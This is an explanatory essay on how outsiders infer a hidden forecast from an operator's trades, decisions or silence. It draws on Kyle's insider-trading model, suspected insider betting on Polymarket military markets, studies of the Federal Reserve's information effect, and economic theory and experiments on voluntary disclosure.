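Suppose outsiders can see whether the operator buys grain. From long experience, they know that it buys 90% of the time when it forecasts drought and 20% of the time when it doesn't. It may buy only to restock, or it may forecast drought but not buy because its warehouse is full. It forecasts drought and buys in 27% of years (0.3 × 0.9), and it buys without forecasting drought in 14% (0.7 × 0.2). After a purchase, the probability of drought is therefore 27 / 41, or 66%, and the price rises from 130 to about 166.

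If the operator doesn't buy, the probability falls to 3/59, or about 5%, and the price drops to about 105. Outsiders make the same kind of inference from an interest-rate decision or a withheld statement.

This is a measurable content effect. When the forecast is drought, the price averages 0.9 × 166 + 0.1 × 105, or about 160. When it isn't, the price averages about 117. The hidden forecast therefore moves the price by about 43 on average, compared with 100 if the operator published it.

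The operator would prefer to buy at 130 without anyone noticing. It could disguise its purchases by also buying when no drought is coming, but it would then pay 130 for grain worth 100. A cheaper method is to hide its orders among everyone else's.

Albert Kyle analyzed this strategy in 1985. In his one-period model, the value of the asset, v, follows a bell curve. Here it can represent a sack of grain worth 130 on average, with a standard deviation of 40. An insider who knows v orders x sacks. Noise traders order a random total of u sacks, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1,000. The dealer sees only the combined order, x + u, and sets the price at

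130 + λ(x + u),

where λ is the amount by which each extra sack raises the price.

The insider knows that its own order will move the price against it. Its expected profit is (v − 130 − λx)x, which is largest when x = (v − 130) / 2λ. The dealer needs a value of λ that makes the price its best estimate of v, given that the insider trades this way. Both conditions hold when λ is half the ratio of the two standard deviations:

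λ = 40 / (2 × 1,000) = 0.02.

If the insider knows that grain is worth 170 a sack, it orders 1,000 sacks. On average, this raises the price to 150, halfway to the true value, and the insider makes 20,000.

The price also moves with the noise traders' orders, so it remains an imperfect guide to v. Before trading, the variance of v (the square of its standard deviation) was 1,600. Substituting the insider's order gives a price of 130 + 0.5(v − 130) + 0.02u, which has a variance of 400 + 400 = 800. Since the price is the dealer's best estimate of v, the remaining variance is 1,600 − 800 = 800, so trading reveals half of the insider's information, measured by variance, even though the insider tries to hide it.

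More noise trading does not make the insider's secret safer. If the noise traders' orders were twice as large, the insider would double its own order and its profit, and the price would still reveal half the variance. The fraction is exactly half only because of Kyle's assumptions, which include one insider and one round of trading. When he let the insider trade continuously, the price reflected everything the insider knew by the end of trading.

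Kyle's dealer responds to orders only because it knows an insider may be behind them. A dealer who had never heard of the forecaster would attribute 1,000 extra sacks to chance and leave the price at 130. So in this model, the content of a secret forecast reaches the price because people know the forecaster exists. The same knowledge makes trading more expensive for everyone. A baker who orders 1,000 sacks for a large batch of bread also moves the price to 150, even when no drought is coming.

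Traders often can't tell whether the people moving the market know anything. *Signal or noise?* (Banerjee and Green, 2015) models investors who can work out the signal that others are trading on but are unsure whether it is information or noise. A surprising signal changes what these investors expect the asset to be worth, but it also makes them less certain, because their estimate now depends heavily on whether the signal is real. Cautious investors pay less for an uncertain asset, so both effects lower the price when the news is bad, but they push it in opposite directions when the news is good.

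Better news can lead to a lower price, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the uninformed investors alone set the price, which is 100 when the signal contains no surprise. They think there is a 50% chance that a signal is real. A signal that the asset is worth s more than usual raises their estimate by s / 2, but they subtract 0.01s² for the added uncertainty. A signal of +20 therefore raises the price to 106, and a signal of −20 lowers it to 86. A signal of +60 lowers the price to 94. In the full model, too, better news sometimes leads to a lower price, even though the traders who received the signal want to buy more.

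In Banerjee and Green's model, investors compare the signals with what the asset pays. When a payment is far from what the signal led them to expect, they become less confident that the others are informed, which can increase their uncertainty and make prices more volatile in later periods. An accurate secret forecaster could therefore have little influence on prices at first and much more once outsiders have seen its operator proved right several times.

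### Bets on secret military plans

A soldier who knows the date of an attack can forecast it almost perfectly. Since 2025, users of Polymarket, an online exchange, have placed large bets on several such attacks. They buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. Polymarket records every trade on a public ledger under the address of the account, or wallet, that made it. Other traders can watch a suspected insider's bets as they happen, but they don't know who the suspect is or what that person knows.

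Suspiciously successful bets are common in these markets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers every market that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defines longshots as bets of at least $2,500 at a price of 35 cents or less, which should win at most 35% of the time. Only 14% of all longshots won, but 52% of those on military and defense events did.

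The collective acknowledges that unexpected wins need not come from insiders. Many longshots on Donald Trump won in 2024 because the market had underestimated his chances. The New Republic's *Trump's War Sparks Tsunami of Insider Trading* quotes the collective's finding that 19 longshot bets, totaling $164,292, went into winning markets in the hours before the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Bets on the same attack tend to win or lose together, so these are much weaker evidence than 19 correct predictions about separate events. Even so, the American military had used decoys and stealth aircraft to hide the strike's timing, so it is less likely that the bettors made a lucky guess from public news.

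A second report, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), tried to identify the insiders. It sorted the 12,355 wallets behind 78,496 longshots into four groups and called the 556 most suspicious wallets "Orcas". An Orca bets on only one or two types of market and wins at least 75% of its longshots. The collective's press release about the report, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, counts 152 Orcas active in military markets, with combined winnings of more than $8 million. Orcas earned an average return of 132%, while high-volume traders, or "Whales", lost 2% and partly automated wallets, or "Bots", lost 1%.

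The 132% return adds almost nothing to the case that Orcas are insiders. Someone who places equal bets at 35 cents, holds them until the market settles and wins 75% of them makes a 114% return, or more if the price was lower. The collective chose wallets that had won at least that often, so their returns were bound to be high. Luck alone would also produce some such wallets. If 1,000 people with no inside information each placed four independent bets at a fair price of 35 cents, about 126 of them would win at least three.

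Evidence that was not used to select the Orcas is more useful. More than half of them placed their first longshot within two days of opening an account, and they were more likely than other longshot bettors to withdraw their winnings as ordinary money. This suggests that they were not regular users of Polymarket or cryptocurrency, as one would expect of people who joined to exploit a particular secret. But newcomers who joined because war was in the news might behave the same way.

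The Anti-Corruption Data Collective also found signs of a content effect. Around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, Orcas bet first, and Whales and Bots then took the same positions. If the later traders were copying, they were acting on secret plans they had never seen. According to the press release, large traders "tend to follow" Orcas. In its summary of the report, the collective is more cautious and describes the order of the bets as "consistent with" copying.

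The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because there are only two episodes and an attack is usually preceded by public news that could prompt everyone to bet. Suspected insiders might have just responded to that news faster. To separate copying from a shared response to news, researchers could compare what Whales and Bots did after an Orca's bet with what they did after an equally large bet by an ordinary wallet in the same market. They could also check whether the large traders followed Orcas into bets that lost.

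Some traders are trying to copy insiders. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, developers have built AI bots to detect possible insider trading and alert their users. Making money this way seems harder. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia (2026) studied historically profitable Polymarket wallets and built a system that copied their trades in real time. The experiment showed how difficult it is to profit by copying a wallet with a good record. The price may move before a copier can buy, as Kyle's model would suggest, and many successful wallets may only have been lucky.

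A much larger study offers better evidence that informed trading moves prices on Polymarket, though not that the information is secret. Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues examined the platform's complete trading history from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts. Nechepurenko (2026) explains in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* that the team ran 10,000 simulations for each account, keeping its choice of events, stakes and timing but randomly reversing the direction of its bets. They classified an account as skilled if its real profit was higher than in almost all of its simulations.

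About 3% of accounts passed this test. Their orders predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome. When the researchers classified accounts using only some of the events, 44% of those labeled skilled qualified again on the remaining events, compared with roughly 10% of mutual-fund managers in similar studies. Luck in one set of events should not carry over to another, so this reduces the risk of mistaking lucky accounts for skilled ones. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of the researchers credits the market's accuracy to this informed minority rather than to the wisdom of the crowd.

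But skill could come from careful research or a good statistical model. The test also excludes accounts that bet on fewer than ten events, so it misses an insider who bets once and disappears. The researchers screened separately for new accounts that placed large bets on a single event and then went inactive, and flagged 1,950. Nechepurenko points out that nobody knows how many of these belong to insiders. Another team, Mitts and Ofir, estimated the profits from suspicious trades at about $143 million, according to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026). Researchers can't tell from the ledger how much of that money came from secrets.

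### The February 2026 bets on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the hours before, six newly created wallets bought shares in a market on whether the United States would strike by that date, and together earned about $1.2 million, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *From Iran to Taylor Swift*. Financial Express' *Polymarket's 'war profit'* puts the profit of six new accounts at about $1 million. It also reports that twelve new accounts had staked nearly $67,000 on an attack by that Saturday morning, and that about half of the bets came in the last six hours.

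The article also summarizes a Financial Times analysis that found 13 suspicious accounts by searching for unusually large bets and then for wallets that had bet only on Iran, never sold early and never lost. This search excluded any wallet that had bet in the same way and been wrong. At least one large bet of this kind failed earlier that month, when someone lost almost $100,000 by betting on a strike before February 9. With $529 million traded on the timing of the strikes, some people were bound to place large bets at the right moment by chance.

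*Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in May, Bubblemaps, a firm that analyzes cryptocurrency transactions, linked nine accounts that had won more than $2.4 million on the war. The accounts had placed more than 80 bets with a success rate of 98%, and the firm's chief executive said that luck alone could not explain the results. A success rate is hard to judge without the prices, because someone who buys only at 95 cents should win 95% of the time. The size of the profit makes it less plausible that these accounts simply bought at high prices. Still, a group with sharp judgment about one war could win many related bets without seeing any secret plans.

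Prosecutors have brought charges over other bets. In April 2026 they accused Gannon Van Dyke, an American soldier involved in planning the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, of using classified information to make $409,881 on Polymarket. Israeli authorities charged a military reservist and a civilian with using secret information about operations in Iran to place bets, according to The Straits Times' *Polymarket investigates suspicious trades on Israel election*. These cases are still accusations, but they rest on what particular people allegedly knew, which a pattern of bets can't establish. They make it more plausible that insiders also placed some of the February bets, but don't show which ones.

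The publicity doesn't seem to have driven other bettors away, although adverse selection suggests it might. Weekly betting on geopolitical events rose from $164 million to $425 million around the time of the attack, Financial Express reported. Suspicion may still have had an effect, because the war itself attracted people to these markets, and more might have joined if they had trusted them. But the increase suggests that many bettors either underestimate the danger of betting against insiders or accept it for the sake of the gamble, much as the noise traders do in Kyle's model. Some may even see insiders as an opportunity, if they expect to copy their bets.

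Copiers can also mistake an ordinary gambler for an insider. Shortly before the November 2026 American elections, a Polymarket user bet $191,277 on the Republican candidate for the Senate in Nebraska and $622,608 on a Democratic victory in Michigan. The user placed most of the Nebraska bet about an hour before The New York Times and Siena published a poll favoring the same candidate, and another of their polls soon favored the Democrat in Michigan. Researchers at Vanderbilt University flagged the bets as suspicious. The suspected secret was itself a kind of forecast, an unpublished poll that people knew was coming.

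The trader's other transactions made the insider-trading theory less convincing. The Block's *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* (2026) found that the trader had a long history of large, risky trades. They placed the Michigan bet while the pollsters were still collecting answers, and held both bets until Election Day instead of selling when the polls moved the price. Rajiv Sethi, an economist who reviewed the findings, thought the trader was simply betting on who would win. Anyone who copied the bets to profit from a leaked poll would have made money, because both candidates won, but they would have been acting on a forecast that the trader had probably never seen.

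## Do people infer a central bank's confidential forecast from its decisions?

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, offers a better test of whether outsiders can infer a secret forecast than Polymarket does. Anyone who copies a suspected insider on Polymarket has only a few bets to go on and may never learn what the insider knew. The Federal Reserve has produced confidential forecasts since at least 1965 while making decisions that everyone can see, and it eventually releases the forecasts, so economists can check what outsiders could have learned from its actions.

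The Fed's staff finish their forecast, which economists call the Greenbook, a few days before each scheduled meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee. The committee then sets a target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate banks charge each other for overnight loans. The Fed keeps each Greenbook confidential for about five years but makes the rate decision public at once. Before February 1994, when the committee began announcing decisions in press releases, traders could work them out the next morning from the Fed's dealings in the money market.

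Economists call it a Fed information effect when people revise their view of the economy because a Fed decision hints at what the Fed expects. This is a content effect that reaches outsiders through the Fed's actions.

### Why a rate rise can look like good news

Higher interest rates normally slow the economy, so a surprise rise should make people expect less growth. But the Fed also raises rates when it expects a boom, so outsiders who think it knows more than they do might expect more growth.

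A simple example with invented numbers shows how the two readings combine. Suppose the surprise in the interest rate is

s = 0.5d + e.

Here d is the gap between the Fed's growth forecast and the public's, and e is the part of the decision that has nothing to do with the outlook, such as a new member's stronger dislike of inflation. If outsiders attribute a share w of the surprise to the forecast, they infer that 0.5d = ws, so d = 2ws. They attribute the remaining (1 − w)s to tighter policy. If each point of tighter policy lowers growth by one point, their growth forecast changes by

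2ws − (1 − w)s = (3w − 1)s.

After a surprise interest rate rise of 0.25 percentage points, outsiders who think the Fed has no special knowledge (w = 0) lower their growth forecast by 0.25 points. Those who attribute half the surprise to the Fed's forecast (w = 1/2) raise theirs by 0.125 points, and those who attribute a third of it (w = 1/3) leave theirs unchanged.

In this example, outsiders who attribute a fifth of the surprise to the bank's confidential forecast still lower their own growth forecast, but only by 0.1. So growth forecasts can fall after a tightening even when outsiders infer something about the bank's forecast. A rise is more striking, because tighter policy alone can't explain it.

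### What the Fed knew in the 1970s and 1980s

Tighter monetary policy should eventually reduce inflation and so lower long-term interest rates, yet those rates usually rose when the Fed tightened. One explanation was that investors saw the tightening as a sign that the Fed expected more inflation. In *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996), an early version of an article published in 2000, Romer and Romer tested this explanation by comparing the Greenbook with three sets of commercial forecasts.

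They first checked whether the Fed knew anything that commercial forecasters didn't. Using Greenbooks from November 1965 to December 1991, they tested whether the gap between the Fed's inflation forecast and a commercial one predicted the commercial forecaster's error. Beyond the current quarter, the error was typically 1 to 1.5 times the gap. So if a commercial forecaster predicted inflation of 4% and the Fed predicted 5%, inflation averaged at least 5%. Someone who could see both forecasts would have done best to ignore the commercial one.

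The Fed gets official statistics at most a few days early, which can't explain an advantage that lasted for many quarters. The advantage doesn't seem to have come from knowing its own plans either. Looser policy raises inflation, so if the Fed had merely known its plans, its inflation forecasts should have been unusually high before it loosened. Instead, they tended to be high before it tightened. The Romers thought the most likely explanation was that the Fed's staff were better at interpreting public information.

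The Romers then tested whether the Fed's decisions revealed any of this advantage, using rate changes from 1974 to 1979 and from 1984 to 1991. When the Fed raised its target by one percentage point, its inflation forecast for the coming year was on average about 0.25 points above the commercial forecasts. A rate rise was therefore a clue to the hidden forecast, though most of the individual estimates were only marginally significant.

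After a one-point rise in the target, commercial forecasters raised their predictions of inflation over the next year by about 0.15 points, somewhat more than half of what that rise justified. The response was clearest in the Blue Chip survey, which collects monthly predictions from about 50 forecasting teams at banks, companies and consultancies. Forecasts from one large firm, Data Resources, often moved the other way.

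Forecasters may have responded too little because the Fed's rate decisions were hard to interpret. To learn what a rate rise usually implied about the Greenbook, they would have had to compare past decisions with Greenbooks more than five years old. The tightening itself would also have reduced later inflation, so adopting the Fed's whole forecast might have been a mistake.

### Surprises measured in half an hour

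A rate change that everyone expected reveals nothing new. *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2013, revised 2018) isolated the unexpected part by measuring how interest-rate futures moved in a 30-minute window around each scheduled announcement. These contracts pay according to future interest rates, so their prices reflect what traders expect. Anything traders knew before the window opened should already be in the price.

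Nakamura and Steinsson found that forecasts of economic growth rose after surprise tightenings. Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”*, reproduced this result for 120 announcements between January 1995 and March 2014. Each percentage point of surprise was associated with a 0.92-point increase in the average Blue Chip growth forecast. A typical surprise was only about 0.05 points, which corresponds to a forecast revision of about 0.05 points. Surprises explained 6% of the variation in forecast revisions.

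Nakamura and Steinsson then built a model in which an announcement can change people's beliefs about the natural rate of interest, the inflation-adjusted rate that would keep output at its normal level. They estimated that about two-thirds of the response of inflation-adjusted rates came from these changes in belief and the rest from tighter policy. But they fitted the model partly to the rise in growth forecasts, so the two-thirds estimate is too high if that rise had another cause.

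Even a real information effect may change the economy less than it changes forecasts. If the Fed correctly foresees a boom, much of the boom would have happened without the announcement, and people would have learned about it from other sources. Nakamura and Steinsson point out that the information in the announcement affects the economy only through what people do differently because they learned earlier.

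### Public news that affected both sides

Bauer and Swanson argue that timing explains the growth result. The Blue Chip survey is taken in the first few days of the month, while the committee's announcement comes, on average, on the 17th. In between, the government usually publishes its employment report and many other statistics. Suppose the employment report is strong. Forecasters raise their growth forecasts, and the committee raises rates by more than traders expected. The next month's survey then shows higher growth forecasts after a surprise tightening, even if no forecaster learned anything from the Fed.

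Much of the original correlation came from months that fit this explanation. The eight most influential months included March 2001, September 2007 and January 2008, when the economy was weakening, and May and November 1999, when it was strengthening.

Bauer and Swanson argue that the price did not fully reflect the employment report before the half-hour window opened because traders, who had read the report, underestimated how strongly the Fed would react to it. Suppose the Fed raises its rate by 0.5 points for each point that output is above normal, but traders believe it raises the rate by only 0.4. If output is two points above normal, traders expect a rise of 0.8 points and get 1.0. The surprise is 0.2 points, although everyone has the same information about the economy. In a slump of the same size, the surprise is −0.2 points.

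Traders would eventually learn the Fed's rule if it stayed the same. Bauer and Swanson suggest that the Fed kept becoming more responsive, so traders kept underestimating how responsive it was. They also found that news available before the announcement explained 12% to 20% of the variation in surprises, depending on how they measured the surprises. Nakamura and Steinsson had warned that this kind of evidence is hard to interpret, because researchers who try enough predictors will find some that work by chance, and because traders may reasonably have allowed for rare events that never happened. They also acknowledged that their test of growth forecasts needs a stronger assumption than their tests of interest rates, because it compares a surprise measured over half an hour with forecast revisions made over a month.

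Bauer and Swanson repeated the analysis with 217 announcements from January 1990 to June 2019, first without accounting for earlier economic news and then accounting for it. The table shows how forecasts changed for each percentage point of surprise tightening.

| Forecast | Usual effect of tighter policy | Ignoring earlier news | Allowing for earlier news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises | −0.39 | +0.33 |
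| Growth | Falls | +0.33 | −0.59 |
| Inflation | Falls | +0.29 | −0.04 |

All three signs reversed. The growth effect had already shrunk from 0.92 to 0.33 and lost statistical significance in the longer sample, so the original result also depended on which years and announcements were included.

The new growth estimate is imprecise enough that people could still be inferring something about the bank's forecast. An interval of two standard errors around the estimate runs from about −1.1 to −0.1. Growth forecasts probably fall overall, but they might fall further if nobody saw a hint of good news in the decision. Bauer and Swanson say their results do not rule out a small information effect.

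### How to separate inference from a shared response to news

Controlling for news can't by itself show whether people infer the bank's forecast from its decisions, because forecasters read far more than any statistical model can include. Researchers can also measure people's reactions immediately after the announcement, before other news arrives.

Stock prices offer a way to test whether investors infer a central bank's forecast from its rate decisions. Higher interest rates normally lower stock prices, but if a rate rise also signals a stronger economy, prices should fall less or even rise. Bauer and Swanson compared the ten announcements that contributed most to the original growth result with the other 110. If those ten had revealed especially good or bad news about the economy, stock prices should have fallen less per percentage point of surprise tightening. They fell by about 8% in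 the ten cases and 7% in the others, a difference well within the margin of error. The test shows no sign of a large information effect, but it could have missed a moderate one.

Daily forecasts would provide a more direct test. Macroeconomic Advisers, a commercial firm, continually updates its estimate of growth in the current and next quarters. Bauer and Swanson had its updates going back to 2002, and in them the firm never changed its estimate in response to a committee announcement. This evidence comes from only one firm and doesn't cover growth beyond the next quarter, but it isn't confounded by a month's worth of other news.

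In July 2019 the two economists also asked the chief economists at all 52 firms in the Blue Chip panel how a surprise rise in the federal funds rate would affect their growth forecasts. Of the 36 who replied, 18 said they would lower their forecasts, 13 said they wouldn't change them, and none said they would generally raise them. The other five said it depended on the circumstances, and one would ask, "Does the Fed know something?"

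People who sell forecasts might not like to admit that they borrow from the Fed, even in a confidential survey. Practices in 2019 may also differ from those in the 1990s. But the survey asked about the projections that committee members publish separately from the staff's, and 24 of the 34 economists who answered said they do not revise their forecasts in response. Economists who don't respond to published projections seem unlikely to work hard at guessing the staff's confidential forecast.

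The best test would use old Greenbooks to compare announcements that followed similar public news, some made when the Greenbook was more optimistic than commercial forecasts and some when it was less optimistic. The difference between the Greenbook and commercial forecasts should help explain how outsiders revise their own forecasts if they infer the Greenbook forecast from the decision, but not if they and the central bank are only reacting to the same public news. Researchers would have to measure the revisions within hours of the announcement, because a good secret forecast also predicts the public news of the following weeks, which would itself lead outsiders to revise.

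The Romers used the change in the Fed's Greenbook forecast to measure new information, so that they wouldn't attribute the effect of other news to the rate decision. But the Greenbook forecasts were a month or more apart, which gave other forecasters plenty of time to learn the same things from other sources.

### Does the Fed still know more?

People can learn from the Fed's decisions in this way only if the Fed has information that private forecasters lack, and its advantage seems to have shrunk. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008) extended the Romers' comparison to 2001 and found that from 1992 onward the Fed had an advantage only in predicting inflation over very short periods.

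Bauer and Swanson reached a similar conclusion for 1990 to 2013. The Greenbook and the Blue Chip survey had the same typical error for unemployment, 0.42 percentage points, averaged over the current quarter and the next three. Blue Chip did slightly better on growth (1.60 against 1.64) and inflation (1.05 against 1.13), though neither difference was statistically significant. The Greenbook was clearly better on current-quarter inflation (0.89 against 1.15).

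Two equally accurate forecasters can each know something that the other doesn't. Bauer and Swanson think this is unlikely here because the Fed's staff follow the Blue Chip survey closely. If the staff also had valuable private information, their forecasts should be more accurate than the survey's.

The size of the earlier advantage is also disputed. According to Bauer and Swanson, a 2004 study by Faust, Swanson and Wright found that the Fed's advantage in forecasting inflation came from a single episode, the sharp fall in inflation in the early 1980s under chairman Paul Volcker. But the Romers had earlier tested their results without October 1979 to December 1984, and their main estimates stayed close to one. Different samples may explain the disagreement. Some commercial forecasts in the Romers' study went back to around 1970, but the Blue Chip survey's inflation forecasts began only in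 1980, so leaving out the Volcker years removes much of the Blue Chip evidence.

The apparent information effect has weakened along with the central bank's information advantage. Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2023) found in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?* that both appeared important historically, but that the evidence for them was "substantially weaker" in recent years. Hoesch and colleagues had reported "no empirical evidence" of a recent information effect in a 2020 draft. The softer wording in 2023 suggests that a small effect may remain.

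The studies provide good evidence that the Fed knew more than commercial forecasters in the 1970s and 1980s, and weaker evidence that forecasters inferred part of what it knew. For the period since 1990, most of the apparent inference about growth is probably a shared response to public news, and the rest is too small for existing tests to measure reliably. These findings apply to rate announcements, but the committee's minutes and the chair's speeches may reveal more. Cieslak and Schrimpf, cited by Bauer and Swanson, found a relatively small role for economic information in announcements but a larger one in those other communications.

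### When an action reveals a forecast

Outsiders might learn little from a powerful operator's actions because, as the Fed's record suggests, the operator's forecast may be no better than the public one.

Outsiders may still believe in an advantage that no longer exists. In the earlier example, suppose the Fed's growth forecast matches the public's and the committee raises rates by 0.25 points only because a new member dislikes inflation. Outsiders who attribute half the surprise to the forecast will raise their growth forecasts by 0.125 points in response to a prediction the Fed never made. This mistake is an existence effect because it comes from the forecaster's reputation.

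An action also reveals little about a secret forecast if outsiders can explain it without one. A strong employment report can explain a rate rise, and even an unexpectedly large rise might mean that traders had misjudged the Fed's rule for setting rates. The grain operator's purchases reveal more if there is no public sign of drought and the operator doesn't need to restock.

Operators may change their behavior because they expect people to make this kind of inference, even if few do. In June 2003 the committee cut rates by less than markets expected. According to its minutes, one argument against a half-point cut was that people might infer from it that policymakers were more worried about the economy than they were.

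## What do people infer when a forecast is withheld?

The committee members of 2003 had to make a decision and worried about what people would infer from it. An operator with no decision to make can stay silent, but outsiders may take its silence as bad news.

### How silence can give away the whole forecast

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) illustrates the problem with a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold from 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague or say nothing but can't lie, because anyone can open the box later and check. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers conclude that a box with no label is empty.

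Smith illustrates the argument in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. They can choose whether to show their averages to an employer. At first, only those with at least 3.8 do so. The others average 2.9, so the employer assumes 2.9 for anyone who shows nothing. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 are now better off showing their grades. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 has a reason to show theirs, and so on. This process, which economists call unraveling, ends only when the employer assumes 2.0 for anyone who shows nothing.

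An operator with a range of possible forecasts is in the same position as the students. It publishes the best forecast to avoid being mistaken for an operator with a worse one, then has the same reason to publish the second best, and so on down the list. It withholds only the worst forecast, and outsiders can infer what that forecast is.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used the law of iterated expectations to prove a similar result, that buyers with rational expectations value every product correctly, given what its seller knows. Such buyers are right on average, so they could overvalue some products only if they undervalued others. But the seller of an undervalued product would reveal everything to get a higher price, so buyers can't undervalue any product and therefore can't overvalue any.

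This reasoning requires outsiders to know that the operator has a forecast and which way the operator wants to sway them. The operator must also be able to prove what the forecast is without losing anything by doing so. Milgrom also assumed that buyers can tell when a seller is holding something back. That assumption is hard to satisfy with an AI forecaster, because its operator can ask the same question many times and publish only the most favorable answer.

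Milgrom also considered buyers who have time to examine only some of the seller's evidence. The seller shows them the most favorable pieces, and they assume the rest is no better than the worst piece they have seen. Likewise, if outsiders know that an operator ran its forecaster ten times and published three answers, they should assume the other seven are no more favorable than the least favorable of the three.

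Unraveling also stops early if providing proof has a downside. In the grade example, suppose showing a record is as bad for a student as losing 0.1 grade points. Students below 2.2 then stay silent, and the employer assumes they average 2.1. A student with exactly 2.2 does equally well either way. For an operator, the downside might be that proving a forecast reveals how the forecaster works.

Silence may also mean that the operator's information is out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who hold accurate observations of a changing situation and can pay to prove how recent those observations are. Old observations differ little in value, so even a small cost keeps people with stale observations silent, while those with fresh ones pay for proof.

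### When outsiders doubt that there is a forecast

Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why company managers are reluctant to release information such as their annual earnings forecasts. In his explanation, investors don't know whether a manager has any information to release, and a manager who has none can't prove it. A manager with a bad forecast can therefore withhold it and pass for one who has none.

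Suppose only half the students in the grade example have a record, and the rest can't prove that they have none. Students with recorded grades below about 2.83 stay silent, and the employer assumes a grade of about 2.83 for everyone who shows nothing. If 90% of students have a record, the cutoff falls to about 2.48, so more students disclose their grades and the employer assumes a lower grade for everyone who doesn't.

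The same happens in the grain market, where there is a 30% chance of drought and a sack is worth 200 after a drought and 100 otherwise. Suppose the operator is a government that wants grain to be cheap. If its infallible forecaster rules out drought, the government publishes the proof and the price drops to 100. If the forecast is drought, the government says nothing. Outsiders believe with probability q that the forecaster exists, and its existence is independent of the weather.

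If a drought is coming, the government is silent whether or not it has a forecaster. This accounts for 0.3 of all cases. If no drought is coming, it is silent only if it has no forecaster, which accounts for another 0.7(1 − q). After silence, the probability of drought is therefore

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − q)) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7q).

The table's last column gives the average price over many years if the forecaster exists and outsiders' belief stays at q. The price is 100 in seven years out of ten, and in the other three it is the price after silence.

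| Outsiders' belief that a forecaster exists (q) | Chance of drought after silence | Price after silence | Average price if the forecaster exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 130 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 146 | 114 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 181 | 124 |
| 1 | 100% | 200 | 130 |

Outsiders treat the same silence as worse news when they believe more firmly in the forecaster. Removing the last of their doubt has the largest effect. The price rises by 19 when q, the strength of their belief, goes from 0.9 to 1, but by only 16 when q goes from 0 to 0.5.

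While outsiders are unsure whether a government has a forecaster, a government that has one gets cheaper grain on average by staying silent about droughts. Once they are certain it has one, the average price returns to 130, and it gains nothing by staying silent. If q is 0.5, a government with no forecaster pays 146 instead of the 130 it would pay if nobody suspected it of having one.

This kind of doubt is hard to maintain from year to year. The first proven announcement of "no drought" shows that the forecaster exists, so outsiders will treat the next silence as a certain sign of drought. If the government is silent and no drought follows, outsiders can conclude that it had no forecaster, because it would have announced the good news. To keep bad forecasts hidden over many years, the government needs other plausible reasons for silence, such as a forecaster that works only in some seasons.

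*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests usually show whether a product is good or bad, but are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces only good results, so buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. As a result, they value a bad product at slightly more than it is worth.

An operator can also reveal that it withheld a forecast by publishing it later. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, pointed out that investors sometimes learn bad news from another source, and managers then reveal that it is not as bad as feared. For example, an operator might withhold a forecast of a 60% chance of drought. If newspapers then report that wells are running dry, outsiders might raise their own estimate to 80%. The operator would now want to publish its 60% forecast, but doing so may reveal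 that it had the forecast all along.

Real managers are more forthcoming than these models predict. Smith notes that they often publish bad earnings forecasts, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for honesty. Outsiders who know that an operator has such motives should be less alarmed when it says nothing.

### Do people draw this inference?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of the theory. In the game, a sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. Receivers know the sender has seen the number, so they have no reason for the doubt Dye described. If everyone reasoned perfectly, receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender said nothing.

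Senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones, but many receivers guessed too high after silence, given the numbers senders were hiding. For example, if senders withhold only 1 and 2, the hidden numbers average 1.5, but a receiver who didn't consider why the sender was silent would guess 3, the average of all five possible numbers. If receivers guess 2.5, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it.

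Senders seem to have understood this. They withheld more when they expected higher guesses, and their expectations were accurate on average. Unraveling therefore failed largely because receivers were not suspicious enough.

Later experiments found the same weakness when participants could consult others and when the game resembled a real sale. Senders in these experiments were also partly at fault, because some with middling numbers stayed silent when they would have earned more by reporting them, given how receivers were guessing.

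Shoppers may be too trusting as well. The economist Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had labels, but most of the fattier ones did not. When the rest had to add them, the fattiest lost market share. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabeled bottles, the labels should have made little difference.

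One explanation is that when a sender stays silent, people don't consider what the sender would have done with a different number. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment to test this idea, based on the game that Jin and colleagues used. If receivers see what a sender discloses about several attributes at once, the contrast between the disclosed and missing ones might help them realize why some are missing.

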